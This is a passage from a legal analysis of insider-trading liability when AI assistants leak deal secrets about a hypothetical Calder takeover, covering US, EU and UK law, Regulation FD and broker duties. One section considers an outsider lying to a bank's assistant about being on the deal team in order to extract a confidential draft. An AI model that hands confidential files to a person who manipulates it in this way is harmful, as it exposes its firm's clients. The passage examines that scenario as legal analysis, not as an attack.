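Having the secret does not make the buyer of the Calder shares guilty, though he is the obvious defendant because he made the profit and the trading record is in his name. Baker Botts' *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Insider Trading Liability* (2025) describes a recent example, *In re Archegos 20A Litigation*. The investment fund Archegos told its banks that it could not cover its losses on bets on seven companies' shares. The banks allegedly avoided billions of dollars in losses by selling their own shares in those companies before the public learned of the fund's collapse. Other shareholders sued for insider trading and lost, because Archegos was not an insider of the companies, and the banks dealt with it at arm's length and owed it no duty of trust.

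A stranger who gets the Calder price from an assistant can make much the same argument. How well it works depends partly on whether he noticed nothing unusual, suspected a leak, or set out to get the secret.

### A buyer who notices nothing

Suppose the stranger in the training variant asks whether Calder is cheap, and the model replies that the shares could be worth about $50. He takes this for an estimate, like the price targets analysts publish, and buys. In the Second Circuit's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Obus* (2012), the case with the commuter train, the court said that to be liable, a tippee must know the information is material and nonpublic. The stranger does not know that, so the case against him fails even if a tipper broke a duty.

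The bank's trader has a similar defense, although he owes duties to his employer and its client. If the assistant reads the draft agreement but tells him only that Calder looks undervalued, he does not know that he is using a client's secret. The bank cannot rely on his ignorance alone, because its deal team knows the secret. Rule 10b5-1 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, gives a firm a defense if the individual who decided on the trade was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent illegal trading. The trader's ignorance satisfies the first condition, but the second is harder to meet because the bank's own software reads across its information barrier.

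### A buyer who suspects

In the email variant, suppose the lawyer's agent attaches a page of the draft marked "strictly confidential", and the investor is a fund manager who knows what such a page means. To win a civil tipping case, the SEC must prove that he knew or should have known of a tipper's breach. "Should have known" sounds like negligence, which the Supreme Court has ruled out as a basis for securities fraud. *Obus* reconciles the two by applying "should have known" only to the breach. Whether a tippee had reason to know of it depends on his sophistication and any warning signs, but he must still have traded intentionally or recklessly. A fund manager must therefore meet a higher standard than a retired teacher who gets the same email.

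Not asking where the information came from does not necessarily protect the trader. The Second Circuit cited an earlier case against traders at the end of a chain of tips who had not asked about the source "because they did not want to know".

A criminal case requires more. In *United States v. Newman* (2014), the Second Circuit threw out the convictions of two portfolio managers whose funds had made about $4 million and $68 million by trading on leaked earnings figures from Dell and NVIDIA. The figures had reached the two men through several analysts, and the court ruled for them partly because prosecutors had not shown they knew the insiders had leaked the figures for a personal benefit. Knowing that someone had broken a confidence was not enough. *Salman* later rejected *Newman*'s narrow view of gifts but did not change this requirement.

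A buyer faces the stricter test only if prosecutors take up his case. Manabat lists what the SEC considers before referring a case to them, including the size of the harm, the defendant's possible gain and his specialized knowledge. On those factors, a household investor who made $13,000 is a weak candidate for referral.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth. *United States v. Khalupsky* (2021) involved two traders whose trades on press releases that hackers had stolen before publication made more than $18 million. The court thought a jury could infer that the traders had suspected theft, because companies write press releases for the public and nobody should need a password to read them. But the trial judge had told the jurors to acquit anyone who believed he had received the information lawfully, and not to treat someone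 who was "merely negligent, foolish, or mistaken" as having guilty knowledge.

All these tests assume that there was a breach. If the lawyer did not know about the email and wanted nothing from it, there was no breach under *Dirks*, even if the fund manager is certain that something has gone wrong. In a tipping case, the fund manager is then as safe as the stranger who noticed nothing. Suspicion matters more for the bank's trader, who has a duty of his own and can be liable without a tipper. Once he realizes that an answer came from a client's file, he can no longer plead ignorance.

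### Lying to a computer

A buyer who obtains the secret by fraud can also be liable without a tipper. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). In October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, who lived in Ukraine, put $42,500 into a new online trading account. On October 17 a hacker, alleged by the SEC to be Dorozhko, broke into a server and downloaded IMS Health's quarterly results, which the company planned to release that evening. Thirty-seven minutes after the download, Dorozhko began spending almost all the money in his account on options that would pay off if the share price soon fell sharply. The results were bad, and the shares dropped about 28% when the market opened the next morning. Within six minutes he had sold his options for a net profit of $286,457.

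The trial judge refused to freeze the money because Dorozhko owed no duty to IMS Health or to the company that ran the server. She read *Chiarella* and *O'Hagan* to mean that deception violates section 10(b) only if it breaches such a duty. The Second Circuit disagreed, saying that those cases require a breach of duty only for fraud by silence, and that everybody has a duty not to mislead others in commercial dealings. The court said it was plainly deceptive to gain access to off-limits information by "misrepresenting one's identity" and then steal it, but that exploiting a weakness in a program's code might be "mere theft". It sent the case back for the judge to consider which the hacker had done.

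*Khalupsky* applied this reasoning to a criminal case. The hackers had used employees' stolen login details, and the court held that each login was a false claim to be an authorized user. It did not matter that the hackers lied to the newswires rather than to investors, or that the two traders had not done the hacking. The traders knew enough about the scheme for the jury to convict them.

Suppose an outsider tells the bank's assistant that he belongs to the Calder deal team, and it shows him the draft. If the bank had set up the assistant to discuss deals only with the people working on them, there seems to be a good argument that he misled the bank. A company that restricts access to its files relies on the computer to apply the restriction, so a person who gets past it by lying misleads the company. His lawyers could object that he deceived nobody. *Dorozhko* relied on a 1934 dictionary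 in which to deceive means to cause someone "to believe the false", and it is debatable whether a language model believes anything, but the servers in the hacking cases had no beliefs either.

The argument is weaker if the assistant would have shown the draft to anyone. The outsider's lie then made no difference, though prosecutors could answer that the bank's confidentiality rules put the draft off limits even if its software failed to enforce them. Many lies would also have nothing to do with obtaining the secret, such as a buyer telling the assistant that he is 35 when he is 50. If someone makes the assistant malfunction without saying anything false, his conduct is closer to exploiting a weakness in code, which *Dorozhko* suggests may be only theft.

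Merely asking is probably not deception. Someone who asks "What is happening at Calder?" makes no claim about who he is or why he wants to know. He doesn't mention that he plans to buy shares, but as a stranger he has no duty to. If he asks honest questions until he learns the price, he therefore resembles Switzer, who overheard a secret and used it, more than Dorozhko. This is odd, because he may be the most calculating buyer of all, and a single lie about his job could have made him liable.

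The government might use the assistant's terms of service against him. If they forbade him to seek other people's confidential information, and he accepted them while planning to seek it, his acceptance was arguably a false promise. But courts may hesitate to make securities fraud depend on terms that almost nobody reads.

Courts elsewhere do not have to follow *Dorozhko*. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, said that a scheme is deceptive only if it breaches a duty of candid disclosure. An outsider who lied to an assistant in Houston would have a defense that might fail in New York.

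### Does the trader have to use the secret?

Suppose the lawyer's partner is her husband and owes her a duty of confidence. On Thursday he decides to put his bonus into Calder shares. On Saturday, before he has bought any, the assistant mentions the $50 offer. He then buys the shares without telling her. He would say he traded because of a decision he made before the assistant's answer.

Courts disagree about whether this would be a defense. *Use and Knowing Possession* (Jacobs and Dillon, 2023) traces the disagreement to three appeals in the 1990s. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the defendants had received tips from several sources, including a lawyer at the firm Paul Weiss, but said that public information had led them to the shares. The Second Circuit thought that knowingly possessing the secrets when they traded was enough for liability. It reasoned that material information, unlike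 a loaded weapon, cannot "lay idle in the human brain". This part of the opinion was technically not binding, because the court also found that any mistake in the jury instructions had been harmless.

The Eleventh Circuit required actual use of inside information in *SEC v. Adler* (1998). An insider had sold shares after hearing at a board meeting that the company's largest customer was about to reduce or cancel its orders. He said he had already planned the sale. The court feared that a test based on possession alone would catch people who had not committed fraud. To keep the SEC's task manageable, it allowed a strong inference that someone who trades while holding inside information has used it, but the trader can rebut that inference with evidence.

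In *United States v. Smith* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also required proof that the trader used the information. It rejected Adler's inference in criminal cases, where prosecutors must prove every element themselves. Smith still lost, because the trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict him only if he traded because of the information.

The SEC responded in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1 and its awareness test. An investor can defend a trade that he arranged before he learned the inside information, but only if he had a binding contract, an instruction to someone else or a written plan. The arrangement must fix the amount, price and date, set them by a formula or computer program, or leave him no further influence over the trade. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, most investors must also wait 30 days after making the arrangement, and directors and officers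 must wait at least 90. The husband's private decision on Thursday would not qualify. An email to his brother that day announcing the purchase would help him under *Adler* but not under the rule.

The rule hasn't ended the disagreement. Axelrod and Engelmyer note in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* that the Eleventh Circuit applied *Adler* again in 2016 without regard to the rule, and that the Eighth Circuit required proof of use in 2008. Now that the Supreme Court has abolished *Chevron* deference, more judges may decide for themselves what section 10(b) means. Even the rule separately requires a breach of duty, so a stranger who is aware of the Calder price but owes nobody a duty gains little from winning the argument about use.

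### An AI analysis as a ready-made defense

Axelrod and Engelmyer think AI could help guilty traders exploit this disagreement. A trader with inside information could ask an assistant to analyze the company, get a detailed case for buying, and later say that he traded on the analysis. Traders could already have used Google searches for this purpose, but an assistant can produce a coherent investment case. If the government has to prove that the trader used the inside information, the assistant's analysis might create reasonable doubt.

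If the government only has to prove knowing possession, the defense fails because the trader's reason for trading doesn't matter. Suppose the bank's trader hears about the Calder offer from a colleague at lunch and asks a public chatbot for an analysis that afternoon. Even if the analysis is excellent and he found it persuasive, he still knew about the offer when he placed the order. Axelrod and Engelmyer accept that an AI analysis would do little for a defendant under this test, but suggest that it might create reasonable doubt "either way". That seems too generous to the defendant, unless the analysis casts doubt on whether he knew the secret.

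The defense has weaknesses under the use test too. An analysis he requested an hour after the tip looks like a cover story. He also needs to explain why he bought Calder that day, and in that quantity, when the assistant could have made a case for dozens of other companies. An analysis from the previous month, followed by a small purchase of the kind he often made, would be much better evidence.

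If the analysis came from the bank's own assistant, which had the draft in its context, saying that he relied on it could hurt him, because he may be admitting that he used the secret. His better defense would be that the analysis never revealed the offer and that he did not know about it.

### When many small facts are lawful

The mosaic theory lets investors combine individually immaterial facts. It draws support from *Dirks*, where the Supreme Court said that analysts commonly "ferret out and analyze information". *Newman* quotes one judge's argument that markets can be efficient only if people can profit from the information they generate.

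An assistant that works only from public sources raises no insider trading problem. It might notice that Calder has delayed its annual meeting, that its founder has stopped selling shares and that a larger rival has arranged a big loan, and conclude that a bid is likely. Even if that conclusion is valuable and nobody else has reached it, no one has betrayed a confidence, and the assistant's speed makes no legal difference.

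If the assistant also reads the draft agreement, the public facts no longer protect a user who knows what the assistant found there. The investor Raj Rajaratnam, the former Goldman Sachs director Rajat Gupta and the hedge fund manager Doug Whitman all raised mosaic defenses and lost.

Fragments are harder to judge because the value of each depends on what the investor already knows. Suppose public clues raise the chance of a bid for Calder from 2% to 10%. With a premium of $14, they are worth

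0.08 × $14 = $1.12 a share.

The assistant then finds a note in the bank's files saying that the Project Heron board votes on Thursday. To most people the note means nothing. But the assistant has connected Heron with Calder, and the note raises the chance to 40%, which adds

0.30 × $14 = $4.20 a share.

The trader's lawyers would argue that the note was immaterial by itself. Prosecutors would argue that it was the most important part of the mosaic and came from a client's confidential file. The prosecutors have the better argument if he saw how the assistant reached its conclusion, because the mosaic theory protects an investor's own research, not the decoding of an employer's secrets. If he saw only the conclusion, the government would struggle to prove what he knew. An answer that lists its sources could therefore clear him or remove his best defense.

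### What the chat log would prove

Tipping cases often depend on what people remember of an old conversation. In *Obus*, the two friends disagreed about whether they had talked in person or by phone. The chief executive of the takeover target said Obus told him that "a little birdie" had revealed the planned sale, while Obus remembered calling because he was worried that the company might issue new shares. A chat log would have recorded what was said and when.

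Such records have already hurt someone in a business dispute. Romanek's *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* describes a Delaware case about a $250 million earnout, an extra payment that the buyer of a company owes if the business meets certain targets. The judge found that the buyer had deliberately undermined the earnout, and she quoted at length from its chief executive's chatbot conversations, which exposed his real reasons for removing the seller's executives. He admitted deleting some of the logs, which raised further doubts about his intentions. Legal privilege may not protect consumer chats, as *Heppner* showed.

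In the household variant, suppose the log shows that the assistant gave the husband the $50 price at 10:04. At 10:06 he asked whether the companies had announced the deal, and the assistant said no. His broker's records show an order at 10:15. He would have difficulty claiming that he thought the news was public. If the trader was instead the outsider who posed as a member of the deal team, the log would contain that false statement.

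A log can also help the defense. It might show that the assistant presented $50 as its own valuation and cited published articles, or that the buyer had asked about Calder every week for a year. If the price was on page 14 of a long report, the log proves that he received the report but not that he read that far.

On a shared account, the log may not show who was typing. Korchevsky, one of the *Khalupsky* traders, faced a similar question about an iPad from his home. It had been used to open an email account that the government said the group used to share stolen press releases. He said someone else had used the iPad, and investigators could not recover the attachments. The jury convicted him anyway, but it also had four years of well-timed trades to consider, so a husband who bought Calder only once would have a better chance of being believed.

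## Rules that apply without a fraudulent tipper

In the Heron leak, Rule 10b-5 probably applies to neither the careful bank whose assistant revealed the Calder purchase nor the outside client who bought shares. Other rules don't require a dishonest tipper. US brokers and investment advisers must have policies against the misuse of material nonpublic information, and US-listed companies may not give market-moving news to selected investors while withholding it from the rest. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, market abuse law applies directly to the buyer, regardless of why anyone told him.

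### Virtu's shared passwords

In 1988, Congress required investment advisers and registered brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of MNPI. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act covers advisers, and section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act covers brokers and dealers. A firm can violate these sections even if nobody trades or means any harm. Because the SEC does not have to prove a guilty state of mind, it largely doesn't matter if knowledge is scattered among employees. The SEC can argue that a reasonable policy would have made somebody check what the assistant could read.

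The SEC's case against Virtu Americas shows that the agency can act without proof that anyone misused information. Virtu Americas is a broker-dealer that executed orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. A trader who sees that a pension fund has been buying a stock all day can guess that the fund will buy more tomorrow, and buy before it does. The SEC (2023) alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including those who traded for the firm's own profit, could open a database of customers' completed trades. They could log in with either of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff widely knew and shared. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) lists the database's contents, including the customer's name, the security, whether the customer bought or sold, the price and the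 volume.

According to the complaint, quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025), Virtu had nonetheless told its customers that it had "information barriers" and "systematic separation between business groups". Sidley's *U.S. SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) reports that such claims appeared in public presentations, a customer letter, a press release and answers to customers' questionnaires. The SEC said Virtu sometimes told customers that only employees who needed the data could see it.

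Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) reports that Virtu identified deficiencies in August 2018 but allegedly did not fix them until April 2019. According to a Reuters story on KELO-FM, Virtu said it voluntarily told the SEC in 2019 that more employees than intended might have had access. Virtu also said the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database.

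The case ended on December 2, 2025. Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a court order not to violate section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company. It did not find that anyone had traded improperly on the data.

A settlement does not bind other courts, and this one left the meaning of section 15(g) largely untested. At a hearing in 2024, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier cases had addressed the question. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* predicts that early enforcement over AI will also concern gaps between what firms say about their controls and what the controls do. That is plausible, but the SEC kept its claim about Virtu's policies and gave up its claims that Virtu had made misleading statements, even though a judge had refused to dismiss them. A bank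 could therefore face enforcement over its information barriers even if it has never boasted about them.

### The bank's assistant as a shared login

In the bank variant, an assistant that uses an account with access to everything to run its searches works much like Virtu's generic password. It may be worse, because the trader doesn't need to know a password, or even that the bank has a file on Calder. If the bank's brokerage arm gave its traders such an assistant without checking whether it could reach deal documents, it would probably violate section 15(g) on the day it switched the assistant on, and the SEC could act even if nobody had asked about Calder.

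An assistant's log can show that a particular trader asked about Calder at 11:20 and received the third page of the draft, which would be hard to establish if several people shared a login. This helps the bank only if somebody reads the logs, since the law requires the bank to enforce its policies as well as write them.

A folder that someone opened to the whole firm by mistake is a harder case. The bank has a good argument that its policies were reasonable if it finds the error within days through regular testing and corrects it, but not if it knows about the error in August and the folder is still open in April.

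In the Heron leak, the person who traded was a client. Section 15(g) concerns misuse of MNPI by the broker or people associated with it, so the SEC would probably have to argue that the bank misused the information by disclosing it. The bank's testing would also count in its favor.

These duties do not bind law firms, AI providers or couples with a shared account. They could matter in the email variant if the investor who receives the email from the lawyer's agent manages money for a registered adviser. Section 204A requires his firm to have procedures for MNPI, and a sensible procedure would have him report the email and stop trading in Calder while someone looked into it. The firm could argue that the section requires policies only against illegal misuse, and that his purchase may be legal if no tipper broke a duty. But he can't know whether a tipper did when the email arrives, which is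 a good reason to have the procedure.

### Flexible standard or dedicated AI policy?

Michael and colleagues, the Skadden lawyers, think the existing standard can work for AI because what counts as reasonable depends partly on industry practice, which can develop with the technology. The standard, they write, "does not mean perfection or strict liability for every control failure." A firm that designed, tested and enforced suitable controls can defend itself after a leak. They would extend information barriers to the assistant, so that an employee on one side of a barrier cannot use a model that has read documents from the other side. But they concede that industry standards are still forming and no checklist has been agreed.

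When every firm is new to the technology, common practice can be a poor guide to what is reasonable, because most banks may be giving their assistants too much access. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they would have heard about by radio. Few tugs carried radios, but the federal appeals court in New York held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could apply section 15(g) in the same way, though banks would find out only after the fact.

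Manabat argues that existing obligations do not fully cover the risks and that firms need written policies specifically on AI and insider trading. Firms usually finish testing ordinary software when they release it, but an AI system's behavior can change later, so it needs repeated audits. Employees also use tools that their firms have not approved. He cites an IBM-sponsored study in which 80% of American office workers used AI at work and only 22% relied exclusively on tools from their employers. In another survey, 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools. Even perfect permissions on the bank's own assistant would not stop an analyst from pasting the Calder draft into his personal chatbot account.

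The policy Manabat proposes would allow only closed AI systems that do not train on what users type, and would require staff to promise not to use any others. Different teams, or at least different levels of seniority, might have separate licenses. A person would approve every action the AI system chose, and the firm would regularly check that the system respected the firm's internal barriers. Manabat admits that nobody can count the insider trading that a policy prevents. A detailed policy can help the SEC, as Medivation's did in the case against Panuwat.

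Manabat's survey of existing law covers fiduciary duties, cybersecurity rules and directors' duty of oversight, but omits sections 15(g) and 204A. This weakens his claim about gaps, because those sections probably require a registered firm to do much of what he recommends. A written policy that never mentions an assistant used by every trader would be hard to call reasonable. The Skadden lawyers therefore have the better argument on the law. Manabat is more useful to a compliance officer, who has to decide how often to retest the assistant and can't work that out from the word "reasonable". However flexible the reasonableness standard is, it doesn't apply to the lawyer's firm or to the company that trains the model.

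### What American regulators have said

Regulators have mostly reminded firms of their general duties. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Deschamps Marquis's *FINRA’s 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices* notes that one of those risks was the unintentional use or disclosure of sensitive information, which describes the Calder leaks fairly well. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that FINRA was still asking firms a month later how they were approaching agents.

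FINRA published its next report on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggested giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed activity logs, making clear who can shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading and payment systems. Narrow access would help to protect the Calder draft, but keeping agents out of trading systems would not, because a person places the order in these leaks. As Almazora describes the report, its main warning about MNPI concerns employees who bet on event contracts, which pay out on the answer to a yes-or-no question.

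In October, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027. They include "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI, but the announcement does not connect it with MNPI. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) reports a law firm's view that the emphasis has moved from what firms say about their own AI to how they protect themselves against AI-enabled threats such as deepfakes. Such priorities create no new obligations. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) includes a disclaimer that staff statements have "no legal force or effect".

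The SEC's use of AI in examinations may matter more to a bank with careless permissions. Hunter notes that the agency plans to use it, and quotes a prediction that examiners "may simply find more." An examination contributed to the Virtu investigation. The National Law Review article adds that the SEC's current leadership often prefers traditional fraud cases but will still bring some cases about policies alone.

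### A listed company's own chatbot

Under the SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), a covered company that discloses MNPI about itself or its securities to certain people must also disclose it to the public.

The rule covers disclosures by the company and by people acting on its behalf, meaning its senior officials, including investor relations officers, and any other employee or agent who regularly communicates with investment professionals or the company's shareholders. An employee who leaks in breach of a duty to the company doesn't count as acting on its behalf. The rule applies to disclosures made to brokers, investment advisers, funds and people associated with them, and also to shareholders if it is reasonably foreseeable that they will trade on the information. It normally doesn't cover disclosures to a journalist or a customer who owns no shares.

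Suppose Calder puts a chatbot on its investor relations page. On Thursday the finance staff load the quarterly results into it so that it can answer questions after Monday's announcement. At eight on Thursday evening an analyst asks how the quarter went, and the chatbot tells her that profit fell by a third.

The rule covers disclosures by the company itself as well as by people acting on its behalf, and Calder set up the chatbot to speak to investors. Calder would therefore have a weak argument if it said that a chatbot is not an official, employee or agent in the ordinary sense, so no person acting on its behalf disclosed anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's similar suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. That was a small consumer claim, but it is hard to see why a company should find it easier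 to avoid responsibility for a chatbot that speaks to its shareholders.

Calder would also struggle to argue that the chatbot's answer was public because anyone could have asked. Public disclosure means a filing with the SEC or another method reasonably designed to reach investors broadly, but only the analyst saw this answer.

The deadline for telling the public depends on whether the disclosure was intentional. A disclosure is intentional if the person making it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. The company must tell the public at the same time as it makes an intentional disclosure. After an unintentional one, it must tell the public "promptly", meaning as soon as reasonably practicable after a senior official learns of the disclosure and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and nonpublic. It must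 do so within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

The finance staff did not expect the chatbot to reveal the results early, so the disclosure was probably unintentional. If the head of investor relations reads the chat log at five on Friday afternoon, the 24 hours end on Saturday, but Calder has until the market opens on Monday to publish, unless it could reasonably do so sooner. The analyst will already have had all of Friday to sell. If no senior official ever learns of the conversation, the time limit never starts, which gives a company a reason not to read its logs. A company that switched the chatbot back on after a leak, without fixing it, would have trouble calling the next leak unintentional.

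In 2024 the SEC applied the rule to a similar case. A public relations firm working for DraftKings, a betting company, had posted on the chief executive's social media accounts that the company was seeing "really strong growth". DraftKings soon had the posts removed but did not disclose the information to the wider public until it announced its results a week later. It paid a $200,000 penalty. Calder, too, would have needed to do more than delete the chatbot's answer.

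The rule exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. When it adopted the rule, the SEC said that the agreement could be oral and could come after the disclosure, as long as the listener had not yet traded or passed the information on. If the chatbot had revealed the takeover talks instead of the results, Calder could telephone the analyst and ask her to agree to keep them confidential. If she refused, Calder would have to announce the talks, perhaps before the two sides had agreed on a price.

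Regulation FD doesn't make the listener's trade illegal, and breaking it is not in itself securities fraud. It also doesn't cover the bank, household, training and email variants, because none of them involves the company speaking to its investors, and the bidder's lawyer does not regularly speak to investors on its behalf. Even if the bidder's own chatbot revealed the offer, the rule would apply only if the purchase was material to the bidder, which it might not be when a very large company buys a small one.

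### European law and the buyer

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since 2016, and the UK kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. The regulation applies based on where the shares trade, so it can cover a buyer in California who trades shares of a company listed in Paris. Suppose from here on that Calder's shares trade in Paris and London.

Article 14 prohibits insider dealing and the unlawful disclosure of inside information. Article 7 defines inside information as precise, nonpublic information that relates directly or indirectly to an issuer or its securities and would probably have a significant effect on their price. This definition resembles MNPI but treats uncertain events differently. Under *Basic*, a large enough price effect can make up for a low probability. In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice required a realistic prospect that the event would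 happen, however large the effect. A 40% chance of a bid for Calder probably qualifies, while a 5% chance probably does not. But a step that has already happened, such as a draft agreement at $50 a share, can be inside information by itself.

Under Article 8, a person who possesses inside information commits insider dealing by using it to buy or sell the shares. The article covers directors, shareholders who learned the secret through their holding, people who learned it through their work and people who got it through crime, without any test of whether they knew it was inside information. It covers everybody else if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was. It doesn't require anyone to have broken a duty or sought a personal benefit. The European rule is therefore close to the one Justice Blackmun wanted in *Chiarella*.

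| Who leaks | Buyer under US Rule 10b-5 | Other US rules | Buyer under EU and UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's assistant | Liable if he knew what he had | Section 15(g), for the bank | Liable if the answer gave him the secret |
| The couple's shared account | Depends on whether he owed her a duty | None | Liable if he ought to have recognized inside information |
| A model trained on the draft | Probably not liable | None | Same test, often hard to prove |
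| The lawyer's email agent | Not liable without a duty or a tipper | Section 204A, if he works for an adviser | Same test, easy to prove against a professional |
| Calder's own chatbot | Probably not liable | Regulation FD, for Calder | Same test |

In the household variant, a French or British regulator would not need to consider whether the couple were married or habitually shared confidences. If the assistant told the lawyer's partner about a $50 offer and he knew that she worked on takeovers, he ought to have realized that the information was not public. Telling her beforehand that he planned to trade, as a brazen fiduciary would, gives him no defense.

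These rules change the outside investor's position most. A fund manager who receives a page marked "strictly confidential" and uses it to buy shares may be safe in New York because the lawyer gained nothing from her AI assistant's mistake. In Paris or London, he would be in serious legal trouble whatever the lawyer's motives.

The stranger in the training variant is harder to judge. Under the regulation's preamble, authorities should consider what a normal and reasonable person would have known in the circumstances. If the model's output is that the shares look worth about $50, a reasonable person takes this for an opinion. If the output is that a draft agreement sets the price at $50 and names the buyer, he might suspect a leak, or he might remember that chatbot output can be made up. Checking the news would not settle it, because neither a real secret nor an invented one would appear there.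 Someone who bought shares after asking the model for the figure's source, and getting the reply that it was a lawyer's document, would have much less of an excuse.

European law also covers advice given without its source. Anyone who uses a recommendation commits insider dealing if they know or ought to know that it is based on inside information. The bank's trader who hears only that Calder looks cheap might still be liable if he knows that the assistant can read the deal team's files. Shadow trading is also simpler to address under European law, because news of the Calder bid can be inside information about its rival Marlow if it would significantly move Marlow's price. A regulator would not need to argue about whether a staff policy covers competitors.

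Under EU and UK law, if Calder's own chatbot reveals the talks, Calder must publish the news promptly unless the listener owes a duty of confidentiality. This rule resembles Regulation FD but is not limited to disclosures to brokers, funds and shareholders. Even when the leak comes from somewhere else, a company that is lawfully withholding inside information must publish it as soon as possible once it can no longer ensure secrecy.

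### Whether software output is disclosure by a person

Article 10 prohibits a person who possesses inside information from disclosing it to anyone else, except in the normal exercise of a job or profession. The regulation defines a person as a natural or legal person, so a bank can break this rule but an assistant cannot. The bank possesses the Calder draft because the draft is in its files.

The assistant's answer can be treated as the bank's disclosure on the ground that companies have always communicated through machines. If the bank's mail system sent the draft to the wrong list, people would say that the bank had disclosed it, not the mail system. The regulation's rules on market manipulation also expressly cover trading by algorithm, so its drafters did not think that using software took conduct outside it. The counterargument is that disclosing is an act, and a bank that sets its permissions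 correctly but suffers an unpredictable leak has arguably not disclosed anything. The definition of unlawful disclosure doesn't mention intention or carelessness, so a court that accepted this argument would have to base it on the meaning of "discloses".

The mail comparison seems right when the assistant retrieves a document and repeats it. It is less convincing for the Heron leak, where the assistant inferred a fact that no single paper contained. It is also less convincing for the training variant, where the model can produce the $50 price but the provider holds it only in the model's weights, where none of its staff could find it. It is an open question whether the provider possesses the information in that case.

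The lawyer could disclose inside information unlawfully as soon as she pastes the draft into a chatbot, before any stranger asks about Calder, because she gives it to another legal person, the provider. She needs the exception for normal professional work, which the Court of Justice read narrowly in *Grøngaard and Bang* (2005), requiring the disclosure to be strictly necessary for the job. A tool that her firm has approved, from a provider bound to secrecy, might qualify. Using a consumer chatbot that trains on conversations would be hard to defend. Under *Dirks*, the same act would not make her liable, because she gained no benefit from it that a court would count.

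Good faith is not a complete defense. In 2012 the UK regulator fined Ian Hannam, a senior banker at JPMorgan, £450,000 over two emails. One told a Kurdish minister about a possible offer for Hannam's client, Heritage Oil. Neither recipient traded, and the regulator accepted that Hannam had not set out to commit market abuse. A tribunal upheld the finding of market abuse in 2014, under the law that preceded the regulation. But Hannam wrote the emails himself, so his case does not show what would happen to a lawyer whose AI agent wrote such an email overnight.

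Regulators' statements on AI are only indirectly relevant. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, said that a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA was discussing investment services for the public, not Article 10, but the principle would support treating an assistant's answer as the bank's own. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

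Regulators enforce these rules mainly with fines, and a criminal conviction requires more. EU law requires member states to criminalize insider dealing and unlawful disclosure only when the conduct is serious and intentional. Under Britain's Criminal Justice Act 1993, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew he had inside information and knew it came from an inside source. A person accused of disclosing it also has a defense if he did not expect anyone to trade because of the disclosure. The lawyer whose agent disclosed the Calder price would probably have that defense in a British criminal court, but the regulator could still try to fine her.

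## Liability of the company that provides the assistant

If the Calder price leaks, the bidder may want compensation from somebody who can afford to pay. The lawyer's partner probably can't, but the provider usually can, even though it is the party least likely to have known about Calder. The provider may be liable under securities law for its part in an illegal trade, and it may have to pay damages under private law for failing to keep the information confidential, even if nobody traded.

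### Four routes in securities law

A provider can be liable for its own fraud or for someone else's. Section 20 of the Securities Exchange Act (available on govinfo) covers people who help or control a violator. Section 21A adds penalties for insider trading.

| Route | Who must have broken the law | The provider's state of mind | Who can bring the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct liability, Rule 10b-5 | The provider | Scienter | The SEC, prosecutors and some investors |
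| Aiding and abetting, section 20(e) | Someone the provider substantially helped | Knowledge or recklessness | The SEC |
| Control, section 20(a) | Someone the provider controlled | A defense if it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation | The SEC and investors |
| Controlling person's penalty, section 21A | Someone the provider controlled | Knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person was likely to break the law | The SEC |

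Direct liability suits a provider that trades on its customers' documents or sells their secrets to hedge funds, but not one whose assistant leaks by accident, because nobody at the provider meant to tip anyone. The bidder might instead allege that the provider lied, for example by telling law firms that it did not train on their files when it did. But Rule 10b-5 covers only deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and the law firm was buying software. The provider's own shareholders would have a better case if its shares were listed and it had misled them about how well its assistants kept secrets.

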